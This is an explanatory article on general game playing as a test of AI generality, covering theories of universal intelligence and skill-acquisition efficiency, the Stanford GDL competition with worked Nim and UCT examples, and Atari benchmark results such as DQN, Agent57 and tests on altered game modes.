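# General game playing as a measure of generality in AI systems

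## What general game playing is and how it came to stand for generality

General game playing is the research problem in artificial intelligence (AI) of building one system that can play many different games, including games its designers did not know in advance, without human help during play. The problem dates from the 1960s. Researchers value it because it seems to test generality, which is the range of tasks a system can perform adequately rather than its skill at any one of them.

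A game in this sense consists of states, legal actions, transitions and outcomes. In noughts and crosses, the states are the roughly 5,000 possible positions. A legal action is to mark an empty square, a transition puts the mark on the board and passes the turn, and the outcome is a win, a loss or a draw. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) reviews several definitions by game designers and scholars before adopting a similar working definition. Some of those definitions mention a player who exerts effort or makes meaningful choices. The paper leaves this out because a definition that presupposes an intelligent player can't be used to test whether a machine is intelligent.

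Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play only chess, and its programmers had done most of the analysis of the game before the first move. Legg and Hutter observed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. A general player has to do that work itself, after it is given the game. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013), a review of the contest that began in 2005, described the aim as systems that learn to play a wide variety of games "given only the descriptions of the game rules". That wording fits the contest but is now too narrow for the field, because some newer tests don't describe the rules and the player must find out how the game works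 by acting.

### From Pitrat to Metagame

The French computer scientist Jacques Pitrat wrote the first general game-playing program and published a paper on it in 1968. In a later article, after chess programs had become successful, he urged the field to turn to systems that receive the specification of a new game and analyse it themselves.

Barney Pell (1992) made the case against specialised programs with a thought experiment in *METAGAME*. He imagined a researcher who will shortly receive the rules of an unnamed game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money for every win against strong opponents. If the game turned out to be chess, experts in computer game playing could recommend the latest version of Deep Thought, a champion chess machine of the day. They had much less to offer for an unfamiliar game. Fast search through possible continuations works well, but it needs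 a function that scores positions, and the researcher would have to work out what makes a position good. Existing learning methods were also of limited help, because most programs that learned from play did so by watching or playing opponents who were already good.

A program that wins at one game may show only that its author analysed the game well. Pell also saw that a program that does more of its own analysis may lose to a specialised one, so the less interesting program can rank higher in a tournament.

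Metagame was meant to keep competition as the test while giving programmers no advance notice of the games. A public generator produces new games from a known class, and the programs receive the rules and play one another many times. Pell suggested 24 hours for analysis before the matches, 20 minutes for each match and three minutes between matches for learning. *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (1992), a companion paper, describes a working generator for a class that includes chess, shogi, Chinese chess and draughts. Programmers can still build in knowledge that holds across the whole class, but not analysis of a particular game. A win is therefore evidence of breadth within chess-like games, but doesn't show how the program would do at cards or in a maze.

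### Universal intelligence

Metagame came without a formal account of what strength at many games would measure. Legg and Hutter supplied one. They collected informal definitions of intelligence, condensed them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that picks its next action based on its past observations, rewards and actions. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A game together with its opponents is one example. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which the definition caps at 1 to keep the sums finite. E is the set of all environments that stay within this cap and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. K(μ) is the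 environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

The weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A polynomial also fits these four numbers and continues with 58, but choosing it would seem perverse. An agent that favors simple explanations will do well on average if simple environments count for more.

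Very simple environments therefore dominate the sum. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess takes many bits to describe and the machine is useless in every other environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation scores higher. Legg and Hutter thought this ranking was right, but they were less sure about people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, and wondered whether a human would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

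Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program that might give the same description. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can tell which ones. K also depends on the "reference machine", the computer on which the programs run, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be minor for highly capable agents but had no full solution. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for directly evaluating real agents.

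Schaul and colleagues proposed turning the definition into a test by restricting E to games, replacing K with the length of a game's actual description plus the logarithm of its running time, and giving the agent a fixed time budget. The tester draws games at random, favouring those with short descriptions and running times, and averages the agent's rewards without further weighting, since the draw already favours simple games. Rewards from an initial learning phase do not count, so the agent can explore without penalty, and the agent decides when that phase ends.

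The time limit departs from Legg and Hutter's definition, which deliberately left efficiency out of intelligence. They argued that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Schaul and colleagues replied, in effect, that an agent that takes forever to choose a move should not score the same as one that answers in a second. They also acknowledged that restricting the environments to games introduces a bias. The measure uses a sample of games in place of all possible environments, so the result depends on how the games are chosen.

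### Skill-acquisition efficiency

A high reward can come from fast learning or from knowledge that the designers built in beforehand. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that the basic fault of AI evaluation was its failure to separate the two. Developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited practice. Neither method necessarily produces transfer, in which ability gained on some tasks improves performance on different ones. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 of its more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

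Chollet accordingly defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The contribution of each task has the form

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the full measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, with a weight for the value one places on each. Priors are the share of a solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that someone would still have to write, given the system as it started and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. If that program also copes with the test, the difficulty is zero and so is the credit. Of two systems that reach the same skill at the same difficulty, one that needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience gets half as much.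 Built-in knowledge in fact hurts the score twice, since it increases the bottom of the fraction and can reduce the top.

This formula is no easier to calculate than the older one, because it also relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet published a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), as a practical approximation, but conceded that the corpus did not quantify generalisation difficulty and that its power to predict anything else was unproven. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds efficiency gaps of more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy and takes them to validate the theory. This support is weaker than it looks, because the gaps come from comparing cost and performance, whereas the formula measures information and leaves computing cost as an optional addition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026)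 also warns that a definition so close to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles.

Chollet sketched how games could widen the range. Developers train a system on a game, and an arbiter then produces variants of it that the developers have never seen. The score reflects how much experience the system needs to reach a set level of skill on each variant, adjusted for difficulty. This process is repeated over many starting games.

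The two theories also disagree about which games should count. Universal intelligence, by design, gives human tasks no special place. Chollet considered a human frame of reference necessary because he saw human thinking as itself specialised. For example, people can find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points by eye, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked to find the longest route. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) also favour a human frame of reference. In *AI GAMESTORE*, they propose testing machines on games that people design for other people, because a universal weighting would mostly count games that nobody would build or enjoy.

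Another disagreement is about whether the game generator should be secret. Pell wanted it to be public, so that researchers knew what kind of game to expect and were not chasing a moving target. Chollet objected to public generators in later tests because developers can use them to produce as much practice material as they like. A public generator makes an experiment easier to repeat, but Chollet's objection seems to deserve more weight for systems that can train on enormous numbers of generated games.

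### Four degrees of novelty

How much a game shows about generality depends on how new it is to both the system and its developers. Developers who know a game can prepare the system for it, even if the system has never encountered it. Chollet reserved the term "developer-aware generalization" for success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered before.

The mildest form of novelty is a new level of a known game, such as a platform game with its ledges and coins moved. All the rules the player has learned still apply.

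Changing one rule of a known game can make a good strategy fail. If three in a row at noughts and crosses now loses instead of winning, the board and the moves are the same, but a player who keeps to the old strategy will lose. Other changes hardly matter. By Chollet's criterion, a variant calls for no real adaptation if the simplest program that plays the original perfectly would also play the variant perfectly.

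A player given the rules of a new game has a full description of it but no established strategy to adapt. One example is Turncoat-Chess, which Pell's generator produced. A program playing such a game has to work out from the rules alone what is worth aiming for.

In a new game with hidden rules, the agent also has no description of the game. Legg and Hutter give a simple example in which the agent has two actions, up and down, and sees nothing. It receives a reward whenever its action differs from the one before, so the solution is to alternate. The table-keeping program that outranked Deep Blue cannot exploit this, because it never relates one action to the last. Success requires a world model, which is an internal or written account of how the game's state changes after each action. For this game, one line is enough. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 uses hidden rules on a much larger scale.

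These degrees do not rank games by difficulty, since the up-and-down game is far easier than a new variant of chess. Hidden rules make failure harder to interpret. Legg and Hutter note that in animal research, where experimenters cannot explain the task to the subject, learning what the task is becomes hard to separate from solving it. A score of zero may mean that the player never discovered the goal, or that it knew the goal and could not reach it.

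### Language-model agents and harnesses

Many players in recent tests are language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text. A model becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop. The harness shows the model the current state of the game, reads an action from its reply, carries the action out and returns the result. It also stores notes or earlier reasoning, because the model has access at each request only to what the harness sends. In the harness that Ying and colleagues built, the game pauses after every second of play. The model receives a description of the game, the available actions, recent screenshots and moves, and a scratchpad of its own notes. It sends back a revised scratchpad, its reasoning and five lists of actions, each covering a fifth of the next second. The model gets 120 such exchanges, or two minutes of game time. The human players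 also had two minutes, but they played at 60 frames a second and had no scratchpad. A score in such a test depends on both the model and the harness, since the same model might do much worse without its notes at any game that depends on memory.

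## The Stanford competition: playing from rules written in logic

Every year from 2005 to 2016, the International General Game Playing Competition tested programs on games whose rules they received only when a match was about to start. Stanford University's logic group organised it, usually at the annual conference of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. Barney Pell, who had proposed tournaments of this kind with Metagame in 1992, was one of three researchers who announced the first contest.

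### How a match worked

A program called the game manager ran each match. It first sent every player a start message with the player's role, the rules and two time limits. The start clock limited preparation before the first move, and the play clock limited each move. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* gives the limits as five or ten minutes for preparation and one minute per move.

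Every player sent a move at every step. In a game with turns, the player who was waiting sent a move that did nothing, usually named "noop". The manager then worked out the new position and sent each player the others' moves. If a player missed the deadline, the manager picked a legal move for it. At the end, each player received a payoff from 0 to 100 according to the rules. Games did not have to be zero-sum, so some rewarded cooperation.

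The start message did not include the game's name. A program that had played chess before could use that experience only if it recognised chess from the rules.

Genesereth and Björnsson report that the competition drew 10 to 15 entries a year. The preliminary rounds had games for one, two or more players. The best eight programs went on to knockout finals, where pairs of programs played matches of typically three games. The organisers wrote and chose the games. Many were variants of familiar ones, such as draughts on a cylindrical board or noughts and crosses on nine boards at once. AAAI (2010) promised that year's entrants "previously unseen games" and barred people affiliated with Stanford from entering.

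### A small game in GDL

The competition gave players the rules in the Game Description Language (GDL), which treats a position as a set of facts and uses logical rules to derive everything else. A table of every position and move would also define a finite game, but for chess it would have to cover more than 10^40 positions. According to Genesereth and Björnsson, a GDL description takes fewer than 50 lines for noughts and crosses and several hundred for chess.

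A small version of Nim shows how the language works. The game starts with three stones in a heap. White and black take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins.

```
role(white)
role(black)

init(heap(3))
init(control(white))

other(white, black)
other(black, white)

minus(3, 1, 2)    minus(3, 2, 1)
minus(2, 1, 1)    minus(2, 2, 0)
minus(1, 1, 0)

legal(P, take(K)) <= true(control(P)) & true(heap(N)) & minus(N, K, M)
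legal(P, noop)    <= true(control(Q)) & other(P, Q)

next(heap(M))     <= does(P, take(K)) & true(heap(N)) & minus(N, K, M)
next(control(P))  <= true(control(Q)) & other(P, Q)

terminal          <= true(heap(0))

goal(P, 100)      <= true(heap(0)) & true(control(Q)) & other(P, Q)
goal(P, 0)        <= true(heap(0)) & true(control(P))
```

The arrow means "if", the ampersand means "and", and capital letters are variables. The words *role*, *init*, *true*, *does*, *legal*, *next*, *terminal* and *goal* mean the same thing in every game. *Init* marks the facts of the starting position, *true* marks the facts of the current one, and *does* marks the moves the players have just made. All other words, such as *heap* and *control*, are specific to this game. The five *minus* facts are a subtraction table, which the game needs because GDL has no arithmetic.

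A player derives the first move of the game as follows:

1. The current facts are heap(3) and control(white).
2. The first *legal* rule applies to white, who has control. With N = 3, the table offers K = 1 and K = 2, so white may play take(1) or take(2). The second *legal* rule leaves black with noop.
3. White plays take(1) and black plays noop.
4. The first *next* rule matches take(1) and heap(3) with minus(3, 1, 2) and yields heap(2). The second passes control to black. The new position therefore consists of heap(2) and control(black). No rule carries heap(3) over, so that fact disappears.
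5. *Terminal* requires heap(0), so the game goes on.

If black now plays take(2), the heap is empty and control passes to white. The game ends, black gets 100 and white gets 0.

White would also have lost by taking two stones, since black would have taken the third. The game would still have met the organisers' conditions for the first contest, which were that every player have a legal move in every unfinished position and that, for each player, some sequence of moves lead to that player's highest payoff. White, for example, wins if both players keep taking one stone.

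### Evaluation functions derived from the rules

A program can search a game this small to the end. In larger games, the early entrants looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with an evaluation function, which they had to build after the start message arrived.

The programs therefore relied on features that almost any game has, such as the player's mobility (the number of legal moves available), the opponent's lack of mobility, and how closely a position resembled a winning one. Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, and Fluxplayer, which won in 2006, combined such features with minimax search, in which each side is assumed to choose its best move.

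Cluneplayer spent the start clock playing practice games and used the results to decide how much weight to give each feature. This helped it win the first contest but contributed to its defeat in the second. The 2006 final was a variant of draughts with compulsory captures, and Cluneplayer put a heavy weight on restricting its opponent's moves because that fitted the results of a few minutes of practice. Genesereth and Björnsson recount that the best way it found to restrict them was to give away its own pieces, mostly without being able to recapture.

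### Monte Carlo tree search

CadiaPlayer, the winner in 2007, 2008 and 2012, did not need an evaluation function. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing the game out many times from that point and averaging the results. Świechowski, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Recent Advances in General Game Playing*, divide the method into four steps, which a program repeats until its time runs out:

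1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves through the part of the game tree it has already stored.
2. Expansion: it adds the first new position it reaches to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. Back-propagation: it uses the final payoffs to update the averages of all the stored positions it passed through.

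The difficulty in the selection step is to concentrate on good moves without dismissing others too early. Most contest programs used a formula known as UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which selects the action *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average payoff the action has brought so far. N(s) counts the visits to the position, and N(s, a) counts how often the program has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and the constant C sets the size of the bonus.

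Suppose that a program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average payoff of 60, and move B 20 times, with an average of 50. If C is 50, the two values are:

- A: 60 + 50 × √(4.61 / 80) = 72.0
- B: 50 + 50 × √(4.61 / 20) = 74.0

The next simulation goes through B, although its average is lower. If that average stays at 50, A moves ahead again after four more simulations through B. If C were 10, A would already lead by 62.4 to 54.8.

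This method suits unknown games because the program needs only to simulate the game and read the result. It can also stop at any moment and return the best move found so far. Genesereth and Björnsson called its effect on the contest "dramatic", and by 2013 almost every general game player used some version of the method.

Random play can also mislead. In the three-stone Nim, both of white's opening moves lose against correct play. If white takes two stones, black takes the last one and every simulation scores 0. If white takes one, a random opponent takes both remaining stones half the time and otherwise leaves the last one to white, so the average starts near 50. As the simulations accumulate, the formula also steers black towards its winning reply, and the average for taking one stone falls towards 0. This happens quickly with three stones, but in a large game time may run out first. Świechowski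 and colleagues call moves that look good only until the opponent finds the right answer "optimistic", and report that the method does worse in games that have them. The method does better in games such as Connect Four, where every move brings the end nearer, than in chess, where random play can go on almost indefinitely.

CadiaPlayer's developers added ways of sharing information within a match. One kept an average result for each action, regardless of position, and favoured actions with high averages in later simulations. Another, called RAVE, credited an action with the result of any simulation in which it appeared. RAVE improved play in eight of nine test games. The exception was Skirmish, one of the games without a natural end.

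### Why fast rule processing became decisive

The averages become more reliable with more simulations, but the program has to derive the legal moves and the next position from the rules at every step of each one. *General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019) attributes the slow simulation of GDL games to the language's lack of arithmetic and loops.

Once most entrants used the same search method, a program that processed the rules faster could run more simulations in the same minute. Genesereth and Björnsson wrote that compiling the rules into a more efficient program could make processing orders of magnitude faster. Players commonly compiled them into a propositional network, a graph of true-or-false nodes. In Nim, one node would stand for "the heap has three stones" and another for "white takes one". A third would be true only if both were true, and would make "the heap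 has two stones" true in the next step. The program builds this graph once, during the start clock, and then only has to update its nodes. In early 2015 Genesereth told IEEE Spectrum that a third generation of players dominated the contest because they made better use of the start clock to process the rules.

A program could also save time by detecting that a game had separate parts. If a game consists of two smaller games played side by side, with ten moves available in each, there are 100 combinations at every step, but a program that splits the game can consider each set of ten moves separately. Researchers had published algorithms for this, but as of 2013 nobody had used them effectively in the contest.

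The winners were:

| Year | Program | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cluneplayer | Jim Clune |
| 2006 | Fluxplayer | Stephan Schiffel, Michael Thielscher |
| 2007, 2008 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson |
| 2009, 2010 | Ary | Jean Méhat, Tristan Cazenave |
| 2011 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber |
| 2012 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson |
| 2013 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber |
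| 2014 | Sancho | Steve Draper, Andrew Rose |
| 2015 | Galvanise | Richard Emslie |
| 2016 | WoodStock | Éric Piette and colleagues |

Genesereth and Björnsson's list of winners ends in 2012, and Thielscher's page at UNSW in Sydney confirms the next two. *Woodstock wins the General Game Playing international competition* (2016), an announcement by CRIL, the French laboratory where Piette was a doctoral student, records the last winner. The organisers held no contest after that, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) still listed WoodStock as the most recent winner.

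They also described WoodStock as the only winner since 2007 that did not use a variation of UCT, which is only partly right. WoodStock translated the GDL rules into a constraint problem, so it could rule out impossible combinations and treat symmetrical positions as one. But CRIL also lists a sampling method from the same family as UCT among WoodStock's main ideas.

The contest included exhibition matches between the winning program and a person. The human won the first match, and the program won all the later ones that Genesereth and Björnsson cover, including CadiaPlayer's 2012 match against Chris Welty. A match against one volunteer is not enough to establish a human baseline.

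### Hidden information and learning from GDL rules

The original GDL could not express dice or hidden cards. Thielscher's extension, GDL-II, added a player that moves at random and rules for what each player can observe. Players still receive all the rules but no longer know the whole position. A German contest in 2011 had a separate track for such games, and a program called Fluxii won it, according to alandau's forum post *Past competitions* (2013). Saarland University's *The Games Played at the Competition* lists backgammon, Mastermind and a version of noughts and crosses with hidden information. When information is hidden, a player has to consider many possible positions, which makes slow rule processing even more of a problem. Partridge and Thielscher later combined search with neural networks for such games in *Hidden Information General Game Playing with Deep Learning and Search*.

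Their work built on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached top strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and these estimates guide a tree search. The program then trains the network on the search's choices and the results of its games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this approach as less general than the contest's programs, because people have to design the network's input and output layers for each game. Contest programs derive the equivalent from the rules.

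Goldwaser and Thielscher removed the manual step. Their program turns the GDL rules into a propositional network, which had between 1,000 and 5,000 nodes in the games they tested. It then feeds the node values into a neural network that it sizes automatically. AlphaZero works only for two-player games in which the players take turns and have matching roles and opposed interests. The new program gives each player a separate set of outputs and predicts each player's payoff, so it can also handle cooperation, simultaneous moves and unequal roles.

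The researchers compared their program with a plain UCT program at two seconds per move. In Breakthrough, a board game in which each side tries to get a piece to the far edge, their program won 49 or 50 of 50 games after 400 practice games, which took just over ten hours on a desktop computer. It already beat UCT comfortably after one hour of training. Its advantage was smaller in Connect Four, even though the researchers had tuned their settings on a version of that game. In a three-player Pacman game, the program learned to play the ghosts much better than it learned to play Pacman. In Babel, where three players build a tower together, it never did better than UCT.

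One reason for the difference is that UCT has more trouble when there are many moves, and Breakthrough offers about 16 at a time while Connect Four offers fewer than seven. The result shows that a program can learn from GDL rules without a custom-made network, but not that this program would have won the contest, since plain UCT is a weaker opponent than a tuned champion and the training took far longer than ten minutes. Maras, Kępa and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)*, worked on producing such models faster and with less analysis of the rules. Other researchers have since given GDL games to language models.

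### Ludii and the contest to predict search performance

The slowness of GDL also led researchers to replace it. *Regular Games* (2025) describes "an arms race" to design rule languages that are fast, expressive and easy to use. One result is Ludii, a system from Maastricht University that builds games from concepts called ludemes. Anyone describing noughts and crosses in GDL has to define rows, columns and diagonals in logic. Ludii has a built-in concept of a line, so the description is shorter and the developers can optimise the code behind it. Built-in concepts also give the playing program some help, because in GDL it would have to discover them itself.

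Ludii's original purpose was research on traditional games, and *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) mentions its use in reconstructing the ancient Roman game Ludus Latrunculorum. Soemers, Mella and colleagues counted over 500 games in its library when they connected the system to AlphaZero-style training in *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (2021), and *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) reports over 1,400.

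Ludii held its own playing contest in 2022, but it attracted few entrants. One track had seven registrations and four valid entries, and its winner averaged 0.231 on a scale from −1 to 1 (Ludii, 2022).

A collection this large makes it possible to study how much the choice of game matters. *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* (2024) notes that researchers have proposed dozens if not hundreds of variants of the method, but usually judge them by an average over some set of games, which does not show which variant works in which game. To find out, the team collected 268,386 plays among 61 programs in 1,494 games and began training models to predict the results.

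A contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, then opened the prediction problem to the public. Entrants forecast how one search variant would do against another in a given board game, rather than writing game players themselves. Their forecasts were scored with a squared-error measure, which penalised large misses more heavily than small ones. *Forecasting MCTS Variant Outcomes Across Board Games* (krishnaura45, 2025) is one entrant's attempt. The winning team's GitHub repository includes tools, some of which use ordinary language models, for generating additional game rules.

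### What the contest measured

The Stanford winners were general in that each program could play a puzzle, a chess-like game and a game with simultaneous moves without anyone rewriting it. Most of this breadth came from a search method that works for any game a computer can simulate.

A short program could play any finite game with known rules without mistakes by searching every line of play to the end, at least when two players take turns and only one can win. For most games this search would take far too long, so much of the contest's difficulty came from the time limit. A strong result showed that a program could use a few minutes well by processing rules quickly and choosing sensibly what to simulate. It gave little evidence of Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, because the entrants mostly did not acquire skills that outlasted the match.

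In their plan for the first contest, the founders hoped that players might transfer lessons from one game to another, though they recognised that leaving the games unnamed would make this difficult. McEwan and Thielscher's *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing* reports only limited success in the years that followed. An earlier method had achieved positive transfer between completely different games, but most other results concerned variants of one game.

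Their own experiments with Goldwaser and Thielscher's program show how narrow the transfer could be. A network trained on Connect Four needed 500 rounds of further training to reach a set standard at Connect Five, compared with 2,700 for a network that started from nothing. For a version of Breakthrough with the goal reversed, the figures were 150 and 1,500. Combining several expert networks gave the best results of the transfer methods in 14 of 16 variants. But when the researchers changed the size of the Breakthrough board, which a person who knows the game would hardly notice, the old knowledge slowed the program for several hundred rounds. The new board changed the number of inputs to the network, and the program could not match them to what it had learned.

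The ranking of the entrants also depended on the organisers' choice of games. Pell had proposed a public generator to define the class of games, but the contest had none, and three games per match is a small sample. A final with many optimistic moves would have disadvantaged tree search, and one with separable parts would have favoured a program that could detect them. Goldwaser and Thielscher's results suggest that their program would rank far above UCT in a contest consisting only of Breakthrough, but below it in one consisting only of Babel.

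The time limits mattered just as much. Ten minutes of preparation favours a program that can start searching immediately over one that needs an hour to learn but then plays better. Goldwaser and Thielscher objected that a contest's format should not limit what counts as general game playing, and they saw value in systems that keep improving with more time. That seems right for research on learning, and it also means that a contest result, used as a measurement, holds only for the time allowed.

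Genesereth and Björnsson acknowledged in 2013 that the technology had not yet found widespread use outside general game playing. They also described two harder versions of the task. In the first, players see examples of a game and must work out the rules. In the second, a player receives only a description of its sensors and possible actions, along with a meter that shows how well it is doing. They thought nobody was likely to work on the second version soon, but a contest that began in 2014 came closer to it by replacing board games with video games.

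## Atari and the General Video Game AI competition

Video games let researchers test game-playing programs without telling them the rules. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which appeared in 2012, connects programs to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition began in 2014 and used simple arcade games that its organisers kept secret. An Atari program typically practises for weeks or years of game time on a game its developers already know. Most GVGAI programs had 40 milliseconds per move in a game they had never seen.

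### The original Atari test

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues chose Atari games for *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) because the games are varied, interesting to people and free of researchers' bias, since others designed them for other purposes. The AI player sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score. It has to find out for itself which shape it controls and what earns points.

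The researchers tuned their methods on five games, including Freeway and Space Invaders, and then tested them on 50 others drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. They wrote that, ideally, developers would run the test games only once and change nothing afterwards. DISCO, a method that tries to detect objects on the screen and sort them into classes, did reasonably well on the tuning games but much worse on the test games. In Zaxxon, for example, it averaged 70 points, while a method that only grouped similar-looking screens averaged 3,365.

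Under this procedure, the designers did not adjust their programs using the test games, but the programs did practice on them. On each of the 50 games, a program started untrained and played 5,000 practice rounds before the 500 that counted. The test therefore measured whether one learning method, with its settings fixed in advance, worked in many games, but not whether a program that had learned Asterix would learn Zaxxon any faster.

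ALE can also save and restore a game, so a program can try out moves before choosing one. Using this feature, Monte Carlo tree search scored 290,700 in Asterix, where the best learning program scored 987. The search took about 15 seconds per move, far too slow for live play. The two search methods in the study did better than every learning program and simple baseline in 49 of 55 games. Most of the exceptions were games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are rare and require long-term planning.

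### DQN and the human-normalised score

The early learning programs relied on features that people had designed, such as which colours appear in which part of the screen. DQN (deep Q-network), a DeepMind system, replaced these with a neural network that takes in the screen and puts out a value for each action. The value is an estimate of the total future reward. After a move, training pulls the value of the chosen action towards

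reward + γ × (highest value among the next actions)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published results for 49 games. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score in 29 of them.

Such percentages come from the human-normalised score, which puts games with different scoring systems on one scale:

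(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0% and the human baseline gets 100%. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, give the figures for Skiing, where scores are negative because they depend on the time taken. Random play scores −17,098.1 and the human baseline is −4,336.9. An agent that scores −10,000 therefore gets

(−10,000 + 17,098.1) ÷ (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 7,098.1 ÷ 12,761.2 = 0.56, or 56%.

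The best possible score in Skiing, −3,272, comes to only 108%. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, DeepMind's program MuZero reached 27,469%. The same percentage in two games may not reflect the same skill, and a very high score in one game can hide a failure in another, such as Venture, where MuZero did no better than random play. Badia and colleagues therefore also reported a version that caps the score for every game at 100%. They acknowledged that the human baseline may underestimate how well people can play.

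### Agent57

By 2020 the best programs passed the human baseline in 51 or 52 of the 57 games in the standard set, but they often failed completely in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn its first points. In Skiing, the whole reward comes at the end, so it is hard to tell which early mistake caused a bad result.

Agent57, another DeepMind system, passed the baseline in all 57 games. It learns 32 ways of playing at once. Some add a large bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which keeps the program exploring when the game gives no points. Others are geared to the score and give more weight to distant rewards. A selection rule tracks which ways of playing have recently scored best and uses those more often.

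Agent57 passed the baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. A later DeepMind agent, MEME, learned much faster. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME scored 217,587 in Asteroids after 200 million frames, or 39 days of play, while Agent57 scored 105,058 after 90 billion. In Alien, however, Agent57 scored six times as high as MEME after its longer training.

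Agent57 used one learning method to train a separate network for each game, so the network that learned Skiing was not trained on Pong. Its success in all 57 games shows that the method is general, because the same algorithm and settings worked on very different problems. That success is not evidence of transfer, since no network had to use in one game what it had learned in another.

The games were also no longer new to the developers. Badia and colleagues knew where earlier programs had failed, designed Agent57 to overcome those failures, and compared versions of it on ten hard games from the same 57. The original plan had been to run the test games only once. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) had already pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that evaluation methods had become less uniform in other ways too.

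### What happened when researchers changed the games

A more direct test of what a network has learned is to train it on a game and then change the game. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) did this with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers trained A3C, a standard learning method, on the usual layout and then raised the paddle by a few pixels. With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points, or 11.1 when also given information about the objects on screen. The researchers' system, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects, averaged 41.4 with the raised paddle and 36.3 with the usual layout.

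They did not report A3C's score on the usual layout, so the size of its drop is unknown. A3C had also trained for only 200,000 frames, very few by Atari standards. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) provides a better measurement. Many Atari cartridges included alternative modes of the same game. The researchers trained DQN for 50 million frames on a game's default mode, then tested it on other modes without further training. For comparison, they trained new networks on those modes from scratch.

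| Game | Change | DQN on the default mode | Same network on the changed mode | New network trained on the changed mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Some cars speed up and slow down | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway | More and faster traffic, including buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Breakout | Bricks stay invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move from side to side | 698.8 | 258.9 | 753.6 |
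| Space Invaders | Aliens stay invisible until hit | 698.8 | 179.0 | 518.0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The network's score fell by half when some of the cars moved differently, and by 99% when traffic was heavier and faster. In the heavier traffic it scored 0.2 points, while repeating the best single action would have earned 5.0. The network can't have learned a general rule such as "go up and avoid the cars". In Space Invaders, its score fell by 63% when the shields moved, although that mode was no harder than the default for a new network.

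The network's earlier training was still useful as a starting point. Farebrother and colleagues trained a network on the default mode of Freeway with techniques that discourage over-specialisation, then trained it in the heavier traffic for another 50 million frames. It reached 25.4 points, compared with 7.5 for a network trained only in the heavier traffic for 100 million frames.

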